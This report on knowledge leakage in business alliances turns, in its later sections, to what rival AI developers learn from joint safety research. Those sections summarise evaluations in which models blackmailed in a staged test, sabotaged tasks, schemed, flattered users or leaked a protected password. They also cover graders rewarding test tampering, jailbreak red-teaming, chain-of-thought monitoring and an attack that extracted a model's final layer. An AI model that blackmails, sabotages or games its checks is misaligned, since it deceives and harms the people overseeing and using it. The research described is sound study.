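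Partners that shared manufacturing more often set up a joint venture. Oxley and Sampson conclude that narrow scope and shared ownership can substitute for each other. They didn't measure whether the narrow alliances leaked less or achieved less.

### SEMATECH and its suppliers

Fourteen American chipmakers, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese firms had overtaken them in memory chips. The US Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the chipmakers roughly matched it. The members planned to develop better manufacturing processes at a shared plant in Austin, Texas.

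The members soon ran into a problem because they also competed on process know-how. Two chipmakers can buy the same machines and still get very different numbers of working chips from a silicon wafer, because one knows better how to set the machines and in what order to use them. Members were unwilling to bring their best know-how to Austin. A 1994 study by Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman describes how the consortium moved away from cooperation among the chipmakers and toward work with their equipment and materials suppliers. The consortium also worked to spread results and good practice among members and suppliers.

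This change let the members cooperate without giving away their recipes. Each could say what it needed from an etching machine, help test it, and later run it with secret settings. Better machines were a common benefit, and members mostly did not share the know-how that could have produced large private benefits. Suppliers could still carry knowledge between members, since a supplier's engineers see how each customer uses its machines.

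In exchange for this safety, the members gave up most of what they might have learned about each other's processes. Other chipmakers, including Japanese ones, could eventually buy the improved machines too. Three of the fourteen members left in the early 1990s. The new agenda may have suited them less well than the old one, though firms leave a consortium for many reasons.

In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had led its members to cut their total research spending by roughly $300 million. They interpreted this as a sign that members were sharing results instead of duplicating work. If they are right, members learned something useful without revealing their processes. American chipmakers also regained market share in the early 1990s, but this is poor evidence that the consortium worked, because Intel's success with microprocessors and new Korean competition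 in memory chips would have helped them anyway.

### Controlling what staff hand over

A gatekeeper is a person or office that a partner's requests for information must go through. In their 1989 article for managers, Hamel, Prahalad and Doz reported that Fujitsu sent requests from its many partners through a single "collaboration section". An office like this can refuse a request or spot a suspicious pattern in one partner's requests.

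Gatekeepers work well for documents and factory visits, but they slow the transfer of know-how. Suppose an engineer needs twenty short exchanges with the partner's staff to fix a fault in a coating line. She could have them in an afternoon beside the line, but if a gatekeeper took two days to handle each request, they would take eight weeks. Staff under pressure to finish will be tempted to phone each other instead. The gatekeeper then controls only the questions staff still submit, and may not know enough engineering to recognize a dangerous one.

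A firm can also release its know-how in stages and require something in return for each. Hamel, Prahalad and Doz gave the example of Motorola, which released its microprocessor technology to Toshiba step by step as Toshiba helped it sell more chips in Japan. If a firm releases know-how worth 100 in five equal stages and waits for the partner's contribution after each, a partner that stops contributing gets at most 20 without giving anything in return. If the firm hands over everything at the start, it risks the whole 100.

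This calculation assumes that the stages can be separated. Sometimes a good engineer can work out the rest from the first piece. In other cases the pieces are of little use until someone sees them together, so the partners may miss a discovery they would have made by pooling everything early. Staged release therefore suits the transfer of a finished technology better than joint research, where neither partner yet knows which piece will matter.

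Neither method deals with what people remember afterwards. Many confidentiality agreements between technology companies include a residuals clause, which lets a firm freely use whatever its staff remember unaided after seeing the partner's confidential information. These clauses usually exclude patented inventions and anything staff memorized on purpose.

A residuals clause protects the firm that receives information by letting its engineers move to other projects without proving where each idea came from. It can also help the joint work, because without it a cautious firm might keep its best engineers away from the partner altogether, for the same reason that Cisco worried about "tainting" its independent groups.

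A broad clause harms the firm that reveals its know-how. It covers most tacit skill, so it permits much of the learning that the rest of the agreement tries to prevent. The exclusion for deliberate memorizing is nearly impossible to enforce, since nobody can prove why an engineer remembers a temperature setting. The clause applies to both partners, but the faster learner gains more from it. A narrower version might cover only general skills and list the specific secrets that staff may not use. Even that would not have fully reassured Nypro, since Vistakon's engineers could have moved to a firm that had no agreement with Nypro.

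### How a weaker firm defends itself

When an established company offers to invest in a young one, it might want the young company's technology, so the young company often has to decide how much to risk. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt studied when ventures accept such investment, alongside or instead of money from safer investors such as venture capital firms. They followed 701 American technology ventures through 4,077 rounds of fundraising between 1979 and 2003. An established company invested in about one round in five.

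Investors themselves acknowledge the danger. A former head of the venture arm of Sun, a computer maker, told the researchers that the two sides' interests are "seldom, if ever, aligned". Some corporate investors said they preferred not to sit on a venture's board because a board member's legal duty to the venture could conflict with their own company's plans.

Ventures were more likely to accept such an investor when they needed a lot of money, worked in an industry that requires expensive factories, or could protect themselves by secrecy or by waiting. Stronger patent protection made no significant difference.

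A patent may protect a venture, but Katila and colleagues point out that a strong one may also put off the investor, who often wants access to the technology, so the two effects could cancel out. To qualify for a patent, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious, which excludes most know-how, and the patent itself publishes the invention. Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger (2012), in *The Interplay of Legal Temporal and Social Defenses*, add that legal defenses are expensive for a young company and weak in some industries.

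Trade secret law covers much more, including recipes and customer lists, but only while the firm keeps them secret. A firm that relies on secrecy therefore has to withhold from its partner some information that the joint work could use.

Waiting to form an alliance protects a venture because a finished product is harder to take over or redirect than an early idea. Waiting also has no explicit upfront cost, which may be why vulnerable ventures rely on it. But the venture must do its early work without the partner's factories and advice, when they might have been most useful. It may also run out of money, or find that the partner has invested in a competitor.

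The measures of these defenses are fairly crude. Katila and colleagues rated patents and secrecy by industry, applying a 1994 survey of research managers to all 25 years, and they used the number of the funding round to measure how long a venture had waited. Established companies may prefer later rounds, when it is clearer which ventures are good, so this preference could explain part of the effect of timing. The study measured whether ventures accepted the risk, but not whether their secrets stayed safe.

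One entrepreneur limited the risk in another way. She let a large company resell her venture's product, the help she most wanted, but refused to give it a board seat or shares. The company could then sell the product without hearing what the venture planned next.

### Terms for leaving

A firm that has finished learning may want to leave, and the agreement can make that easy or hard. *Breaking Up is Never Easy* (Gulati, Sytch and Mehrotra, 2008) draws on 29 interviews with executives, advisers, alliance managers and lawyers. It recommends that partners write several exit clauses at the start, each triggered by a particular event.

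| What happens | How hard leaving should be |
|---|---|
| The term ends, or the goals are met or become impossible | Easy for both |
| The alliance is on course, or needs both partners' unique skills | Hard for both |
| One partner breaks the contract | Hard for that partner, easy for the other |
| One partner sees better prospects elsewhere | Hard for that partner, easy for the other |
| One partner depends much more on the alliance | Easy for that partner, hard for the other |

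The winner of a learning race has better prospects elsewhere, so these terms would charge it for leaving. In the earlier example with $L$ at 35, the battery maker would lose 3 by waiting for the car maker to finish. An exit charge of more than 3 would therefore keep it in the alliance, but couldn't make its engineers keep answering questions.

Gulati and colleagues recognize that subtle opportunism is hard to prove as a breach of contract. They suggest that a dispute should move up through both firms on a fixed timetable and then go to binding arbitration. But an arbitrator, like a partner, will struggle to tell whether a firm kept its best engineers out of the alliance.

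Exit terms can also make leaving too easy or too hard. Either BellSouth or TeleSciences could end their 1991 alliance on 30 days' notice, and neither committed much to it. The airline SAS lost about $55 million in 2005 in a joint venture it could not leave until 2008. These cases make the advice plausible, but Gulati and colleagues picked them as illustrations and did not compare the results of alliances with and without such clauses.

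The drug makers Merck and Astra managed the division of assets better. Under their 1982 agreement, they would form a joint company once yearly sales of their products reached $500 million. When Astra later wanted to run its own business in the United States, it offered Merck $4.4 billion in cash and part of the revenue from the joint company's products for ten years. Agreements can also cover a change of owner. One dairy company has the right to buy a partner's share of their alliance, at a price based on book value, if the partner is sold without the dairy company's consent. That clause would not help if the partner bought one of the dairy company's rivals.

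Gulati and colleagues write much more about money than about the know-how that people take with them. An agreement can require each firm to return documents, keep written secrets confidential and respect a division of the patents, but a firm can't return the skills its people have learned. An agreement can also bar a firm from selling a competing product for some time after it leaves the alliance. If know-how loses half its value every year, a two-year ban reduces an outside option of 70 to 17.5. A firewall lowers the outside option similarly, but a partner can spot a banned product on the market more easily than it can check a firewall.

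Competition authorities could object to a ban that requires rivals to promise not to compete. The ban also protects little when know-how stays valuable for a long time, as Toyota's production methods did.

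## What joint AI safety research can reveal about building stronger models

The battery maker in the earlier examples could keep its electrolyte recipe out of the alliance and share the rest. An AI developer will often find it harder to separate what it shares from what it withholds, because the same discovery can make a model both safer and more capable. How much a partner could learn about building stronger models depends on the kind of safety research the two developers do together.

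AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, mistakes, or behavior their developers didn't intend. Alignment research addresses the last of these by trying to make systems behave as intended.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and complete tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Safety researchers may test the finished model, study its internal workings, or change how the developer trains it.

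The times in the table are rough estimates for a rival that already trains models of similar strength. A less advanced developer may lack the absorptive capacity to use the insight at all.

| Safety work | What a rival could learn | Who could use it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on released models | How strong the model is and where it fails | Any developer, mainly for comparison | At once |
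| Test methods | How to get a model's best performance | Any developer with a similar model | Days |
| Interpretability | How a model produces its answers | Developers with specialist staff | Months |
| Training methods for better behavior | Which data and rewards change a model | Developers that train their own models | Weeks, or longer if they must collect much data |
| Accounts of a training run | Tasks, graders, scale and failed attempts | Close rivals above all | Weeks to months |

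Even the longest of these times is short compared with the ten years or more that GM took to learn from NUMMI. GM had to change the habits of thousands of people, whereas a developer can often turn an insight into a program or a set of training examples and try it on its own model the same week.

### Testing models

Anyone who pays for access to a released model can test it, so joint tests of released models reveal little that a rival couldn't find out alone. But results on unreleased models, or on a series of models, can show how fast a developer is progressing. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part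 of a text, and it published its own models' scores over time.

A rival could use such a series to judge whether it is ahead or behind, but not to build anything. Even that judgment is difficult, because scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges.

Test methods can be more useful to a rival. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to get the model's best performance, because anything less would make it look safer than it is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that techniques for doing this can also improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved performance on many tasks, and the phrase is now in the standing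 instructions of some reasoning models. A rival that hears of such a technique can use it immediately. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer a score to aim for, if it wants a model with that skill.

### Looking inside a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one, so its developer often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal computations. If they learn to recognize deception in them, they may catch it even when the model's answers look honest. Understanding these computations might also help a developer find out why a model fails at arithmetic, or which parts to remove to make it cheaper to run.

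Researchers have already used interpretability to design models. In December 2021, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described induction heads, parts of a model that detect when a sequence of words has appeared before and predict that it will continue the same way. In December 2022, a team based mainly at Stanford used a task built around induction heads to design H3, an alternative to the standard language model architecture. H3 did not replace the standard architecture, but the team used published research to get from a discovery inside one model to the design of another in only about a year.

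Interpretability can also help make training data. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had steered a model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by adjusting its internal computations as it wrote, a method called activation steering. The agents then trained the model on the resulting answers. A developer could try the same procedure for another quality, such as careful programming, though it might not work as well.

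### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as a safety method and became central to commercial chatbots. People choose the better of two answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses it to grade the first model's answers during reinforcement learning. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. Their safety concern was that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, and a machine that pursues a badly specified goal may do harm.

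RLHF is a method for making language models do what users want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that human judges preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with RLHF, and other developers soon trained their chatbots in much the same way.

The two laboratories had published the method, so any developer could use it and the benefits were never theirs alone. It is also unclear how much RLHF sped up progress. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well.

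### Whether safety scores track capability

RLHF is only one method, and partners would like to know how often safety and capability go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. To measure capability, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means that the rankings are identical.

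Two common alignment tests correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades other models' answers to 80 questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. The computing power used for training predicted both alignment scores about equally well.

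Ren and colleagues explain that people prefer intelligent assistants, so a test of what people prefer partly measures intelligence. A developer can raise its alignment score by training a larger model, and could then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be uncorrelated with capability. Partners that want a project that reveals little about improving capabilities would do better to calculate these correlations before they start than to trust intuition.

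These correlations don't measure how much a rival would gain by learning a safety method. A developer with good engineers may score well on everything, even if its safety work contributes nothing to its models' strength. The sample is also small. If all 26 models had Arena scores, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

A more direct approach is to measure the same model's capability before and after safety training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report such measurements in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* for ten safety fixes devised by AI agents, each for a different failing, such as deception or sycophancy. The models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed level or rose with eight of the ten fixes, and scores on school mathematics did so with seven.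 But scores for following instructions fell with all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

Each of these falls was small enough to be due to chance on its own. If the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten going in the same direction would be about one in 500. But the fixes shared five starting models. If an error in a model's first measurement had decided every result for that model, the chance would be about one in 16. The fixes probably made the models slightly worse at following instructions, and there is no sign that they made the models stronger overall. A rival that copied one would get a better-behaved model but no obvious commercial advantage. Still, Chen and colleagues were looking for fixes that did no serious harm to capability, and the agents had no reason to look for ones that improved it.

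### Automating alignment research

The system that found these fixes may be more useful to a rival than the fixes. Four agents first survey the published research on a failing. Five others, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then each propose a method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. These five share their results with the other agents and then repeat the process, for up to 48 hours. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the computing power for training.

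On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Ideas from experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from their failures and submit their best result from about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas.

Not much of this process is specific to safety. If a developer replaced the safety tests with programming tests, the agents would look for ways to make a model better at programming. Chen and colleagues don't report trying this, but they expect capability feedback to be easier to obtain than alignment feedback, which suggests such a search could go faster.

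A partner in the work would also learn which parts of the system matter. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the share of the sycophancy gap the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Removing the survey of published research lowered the share from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, and removing internet access made no detectable difference. The team ran each version only once, so these results are tentative, but a rival could still use them as an easy starting point for designing its own research agents.

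However, a rival can get most of this without a partnership, because Anthropic has published the code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already released the code for agents that study how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*), and Zhang, Sleight and Benton released an agent that corrects safety failures (*A3*, 2026). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models were already helping to develop their successors, and asks whether they could help alignment researchers as much. If developers automated their other research first, they may gain little from agents built for safety research.

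A joint project on a leading model could reveal more than the public code does. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chatbot model. A rival that learns a method like Meta's may still need months to collect the data, but it could copy 2,400 examples in seconds.

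Even a short public summary can contain a clue about a company's methods. Anthropic wrote that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. If this refers to the number of examples, it implies that Anthropic normally uses more than 30 million, which might be useful to a rival.

### Safety cases for training runs

Accounts of how a developer trained a model are probably the most revealing kind of safety work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI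 treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because AI models are harder to analyze than aircraft.

Under the plan described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would check their training data for tasks that reward cheating, adjust graders to penalize it, and track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. They would also keep tamper-proof records of their agents' actions. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家, they should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models.

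To give evidence for claims like these, a safety case would have to describe the run in some detail. To argue that the graders don't reward cheating, a developer would probably have to explain what the tasks are and how the graders work. A rival could use that information to train a stronger model. A model learns less about programming if it can get full marks on a task by tampering with the test, so a better grader can make it more skilled as well as more honest. A record of where the developer used each model would also show how the developer produces its training data.

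Other parts of a safety case would give away much less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and isolates them from the rest of its computers. A rival can adopt these precautions without getting a stronger model. Partners could therefore share the sections on containment in full and only summarize those on data and graders. Summarizing would protect the developer's methods, but the partner would have to take more of the argument on trust.

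OpenAI's guidelines concern review inside a company. IT之家 reports that several senior managers would read each case and that any of them could veto the run. Developers risk a leak to a rival only if they check each other's cases or write them together.

### Cooperation between rival states

Bucknall and colleagues consider which areas of safety research would be least risky for rival states to work on together, with the United States and China as their main example. They examine four risks of cooperation: it could advance the most capable models everywhere, help the rival's models more than one's own, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

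The first area is verification, or methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A check usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it is unlikely to improve the model. But inspectors in a data center might learn about its equipment and security, and a partner might tamper with a tool both sides will rely on. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

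They also see little risk in protocols, which are written procedures and standards, such as those for reporting AI accidents. The partners mostly write down what both already know. A country or company may still try to steer a standard to its own advantage, and very detailed standards on national security could give away secrets.

Shared infrastructure, such as computers and research software, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. A cluster built for safety experiments could also train a more capable model. But plenty of research software already exists, so adding a little more may not matter much. Each partner can also more easily see what the other is doing on a shared system.

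Evaluations are the fourth area. Testers may need techniques for getting a model's best performance, sensitive knowledge about subjects such as cyberattacks, and privileged access to the model. Partners can avoid much of this by testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on any of the four. They based this on reasoning and didn't measure how much leaked from any real project. Their four areas leave out interpretability and methods for training a model to behave better, which could teach a rival a good deal about building models. Verification and protocols look safe largely because the partners can keep to what they already know, but this also means they will learn less from each other. SEMATECH's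 members made a similar choice when they worked together on chipmaking machines and kept their production recipes private.

Sometimes a safety technology is so separate from the dangerous one that sharing it carries almost no risk. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. A method for preventing an AI model from lying is harder to separate from the model, because it usually changes how the model processes information or how its developer trains it.

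### What would spread anyway

Much of this knowledge reaches rivals without any alliance, so joint work may add little leakage. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study relied heavily on published methods, and 98 percent of their proposals for reducing sycophancy used a technique from a single line of research. Rival countries also share a lot of research. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, although most American work in the field has no foreign authors. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research.

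People also take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Leike was at DeepMind when he helped write the 2017 paper on human feedback. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, and he co-wrote Wen and colleagues' study at Anthropic. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

These are good reasons not to count every insight a partner gains as a loss. But it still matters how much sooner a rival learns something. Suppose an insight is worth 10 units a month to a developer while its rival lacks it. By revealing it today, the developer loses 30 units if the rival would have read about it in three months anyway, and 240 if the rival would otherwise have needed two years.

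By this measure, a developer loses almost nothing by sharing test results on released models, and little by sharing a method it is about to publish. It could lose much more by sharing a detailed account of a training run, because papers rarely include every failed attempt and grader, and an engineer who leaves can't lawfully take the records and will remember only part of them. Joint work can also lead to job moves, because a developer that has worked with a rival's engineers for a year knows which of them to hire.

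## What rival AI developers have shared so far

In the best-documented exchange between rival AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other access to models that were already on sale. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models in June and early July 2025, and both published their results on August 27.

### Testing each other's models

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, along with the same tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models with its own methods. Both companies ran their tests through the API, the interface each sells to outside software developers. Each also relaxed some of its own models' safety filters, which would have interfered with the tests.

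Anthropic did much of its testing with a Claude agent that invented difficult situations and played the user. Another Claude model then scored each conversation, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. OpenAI's tests included passwords that a model had to keep secret, and prompts that OpenAI's testers had earlier used to attack the company's own models.

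| What the test looked for | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| Secret sabotage during a task | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they did better in Anthropic's setup generally |
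| Obeying the developer over the user | OpenAI | Claude models did very well, slightly better than o3 on one test |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Making up facts | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less and made up more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

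Bowman and colleagues found no model egregiously misaligned. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 percent of all conversations. OpenAI's attacking prompts may miss Claude's particular weaknesses because people designed them against OpenAI's models.

Either company could have done most of this alone as a paying customer. The partnership added the relaxed filters and let each company see the other's results before publication, which reduced the risk of a public misunderstanding. Neither company had to explain how it trained its models. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, was not yet available during the tests, so Anthropic learned nothing from them about the product it would soon compete with.

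The exchange also gave the two companies unequal access to the reasoning of each other's models. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text can reveal a good deal about how they solve problems. Anthropic could not use any test that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI printed passages of Claude's reasoning in its report. In one, Claude Opus 4 recognized an attempt to steal a password and decided to refuse, then gave the password away in its answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding this text, since a rival could train a model to imitate it. Safety testers want the text so they can find out whether a model that behaved badly had meant to.

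Anthropic reported that it found limitations in its models and improved its testing tools. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and that unusual scenarios, such as a model reporting its employer's wrongdoing, were a useful addition. These are private benefits, because each company applied the lessons to its own models. But both companies also published their findings, so other developers could learn many of the same lessons without taking part. Neither company has accused the other of using the test results to compete.

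Anthropic doesn't expect to do this often. Bowman and colleagues write that close coordination takes a lot of organizing and expertise in unfamiliar models, and that publishing test materials may help more developers with less effort. If they are right, the work involved may limit such exchanges as much as the fear of losing secrets does.

### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

After the testing ended but before the reports were published, the two companies had a dispute over a different use of Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. The news came out on August 1. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products.

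OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models. It tested their programming, their writing and their responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Unnamed sources said the results helped OpenAI adjust its models, according to a *WIRED* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, called such comparisons an industry standard and said Anthropic's decision to revoke access was disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

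This is the closest that any developer is on record as coming to accusing another of racing to learn from it, but the accusation concerned a product OpenAI was using as a customer, not the joint tests. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gained. If its engineers only measured how well Claude programmed, they learned how far ahead or behind GPT-5 was. If they also used Claude Code to write software for GPT-5, Anthropic was helping to build a competitor, but OpenAI would have used Claude's skill without learning how Anthropic produced it.

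Anthropic's exception is hard to police. A company that asks a rival's model about self-harm can use the answers to judge that model's safety, or to make its own model safer or more pleasant to use. Anthropic can see which questions arrive through its API but not what OpenAI does with the answers. "Benchmarking" also covers comparisons unrelated to safety, including the comparison of programming skills that was part of the dispute.

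Anthropic responded to a suspected breach by cutting off one kind of access and keeping another, and OpenAI did not close its own API in return. The two companies kept their safety work separate from the dispute and published the joint results four weeks later. Partners that can punish each other in small steps have less reason to end the whole collaboration at the first suspicion.

### The Frontier Model Forum

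Developers share information more regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of such information. The right-hand column below is an inference from the examples.

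| Category | Examples from the Forum | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data | Where another model is weak, and whether its own has the same fault |
| Threats | Likely attackers and their methods | Whom to watch for, but little about the model |
| Capabilities of concern | Skill at cyberattacks, at helping to make chemical or biological weapons, or at acting without supervision | How strong another developer's model is, perhaps before its release |

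Only the last category comes close to revealing a member's progress. A developer that warns the others about a new hacking skill also tells them that it has a model with that skill. But none of the three categories requires a member to say how it trained the model, which a competitor would need to know to catch up.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, members may use what they receive to improve their tests, detect attacks, or generate training data that corrects a known safety problem. This purpose-based firewall allows the information to reach people who train models, as long as they use it only to make the models safer.

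A rule of this kind is even harder to check than one about who may open a file. An engineer who creates training data to stop a jailbreak could discover a better way to generate data in general, and nobody outside the company would know. The Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if members fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement deals with this problem. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the agreement's full text is not public, so it is unclear how, or whether, anyone would enforce it.

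Members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures and doesn't name the companies that contributed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell a member that took much and gave little from one that gave generously. The Forum also depends on its members' support, so it is unlikely to complain about them.

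In 2026 the sharing spread to a more commercial problem, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which developers often do with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is adversarial when an outsider does it without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that the resulting copy may have the original's abilities without its safety measures. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

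The partners' interests are unusually easy to reconcile here. Each wants to stop the same outsiders from copying its model, and a description of suspicious accounts is of little help to anyone building a model. Safety is a real concern, but the three would have good commercial reasons to cooperate even if every copy were safe. Their sharing in this case is therefore weak evidence that they would share a discovery that one of them could use against the others.

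The Forum's reach is still limited. Its director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments.

### Papers with authors from several companies

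Researchers at rival developers also write papers together. In July 2025 more than 40 people, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that reading a model's written reasoning gives developers a chance to catch bad intentions early, but that developers may lose this chance if they train models in ways that make the reasoning less honest or less readable. They asked developers to measure how well people and other programs can monitor this reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

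The paper mainly stated a shared position and described no joint experiment on anyone's unreleased models. It could still have influenced competition, because a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable may give up a more efficient way of training. That is easier to do if rivals do the same, but the paper did not require any developer to do so.

Other papers came from joint technical work. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Anthropic describes another project, in which participants in its fellowship program worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company. They generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles, and found that models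 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often chose very differently. In both cases the researchers studied things that were already public and published what they found. Anything they shared privately would have been the know-how that colleagues pick up by working together, which no paper records.

A 2024 paper shows that security research can uncover a rival's secrets even through a public API. A team mostly from Google DeepMind and universities, with one member at OpenAI, extracted the final layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20. This also revealed the models' width, a basic feature of their design. The team worked out the width of the more important GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI changed its API to make the attack harder. The Google researchers had learned something that OpenAI wanted to keep secret, although this one number would hardly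 have helped them build a better model.

### Disclosure to outside evaluators

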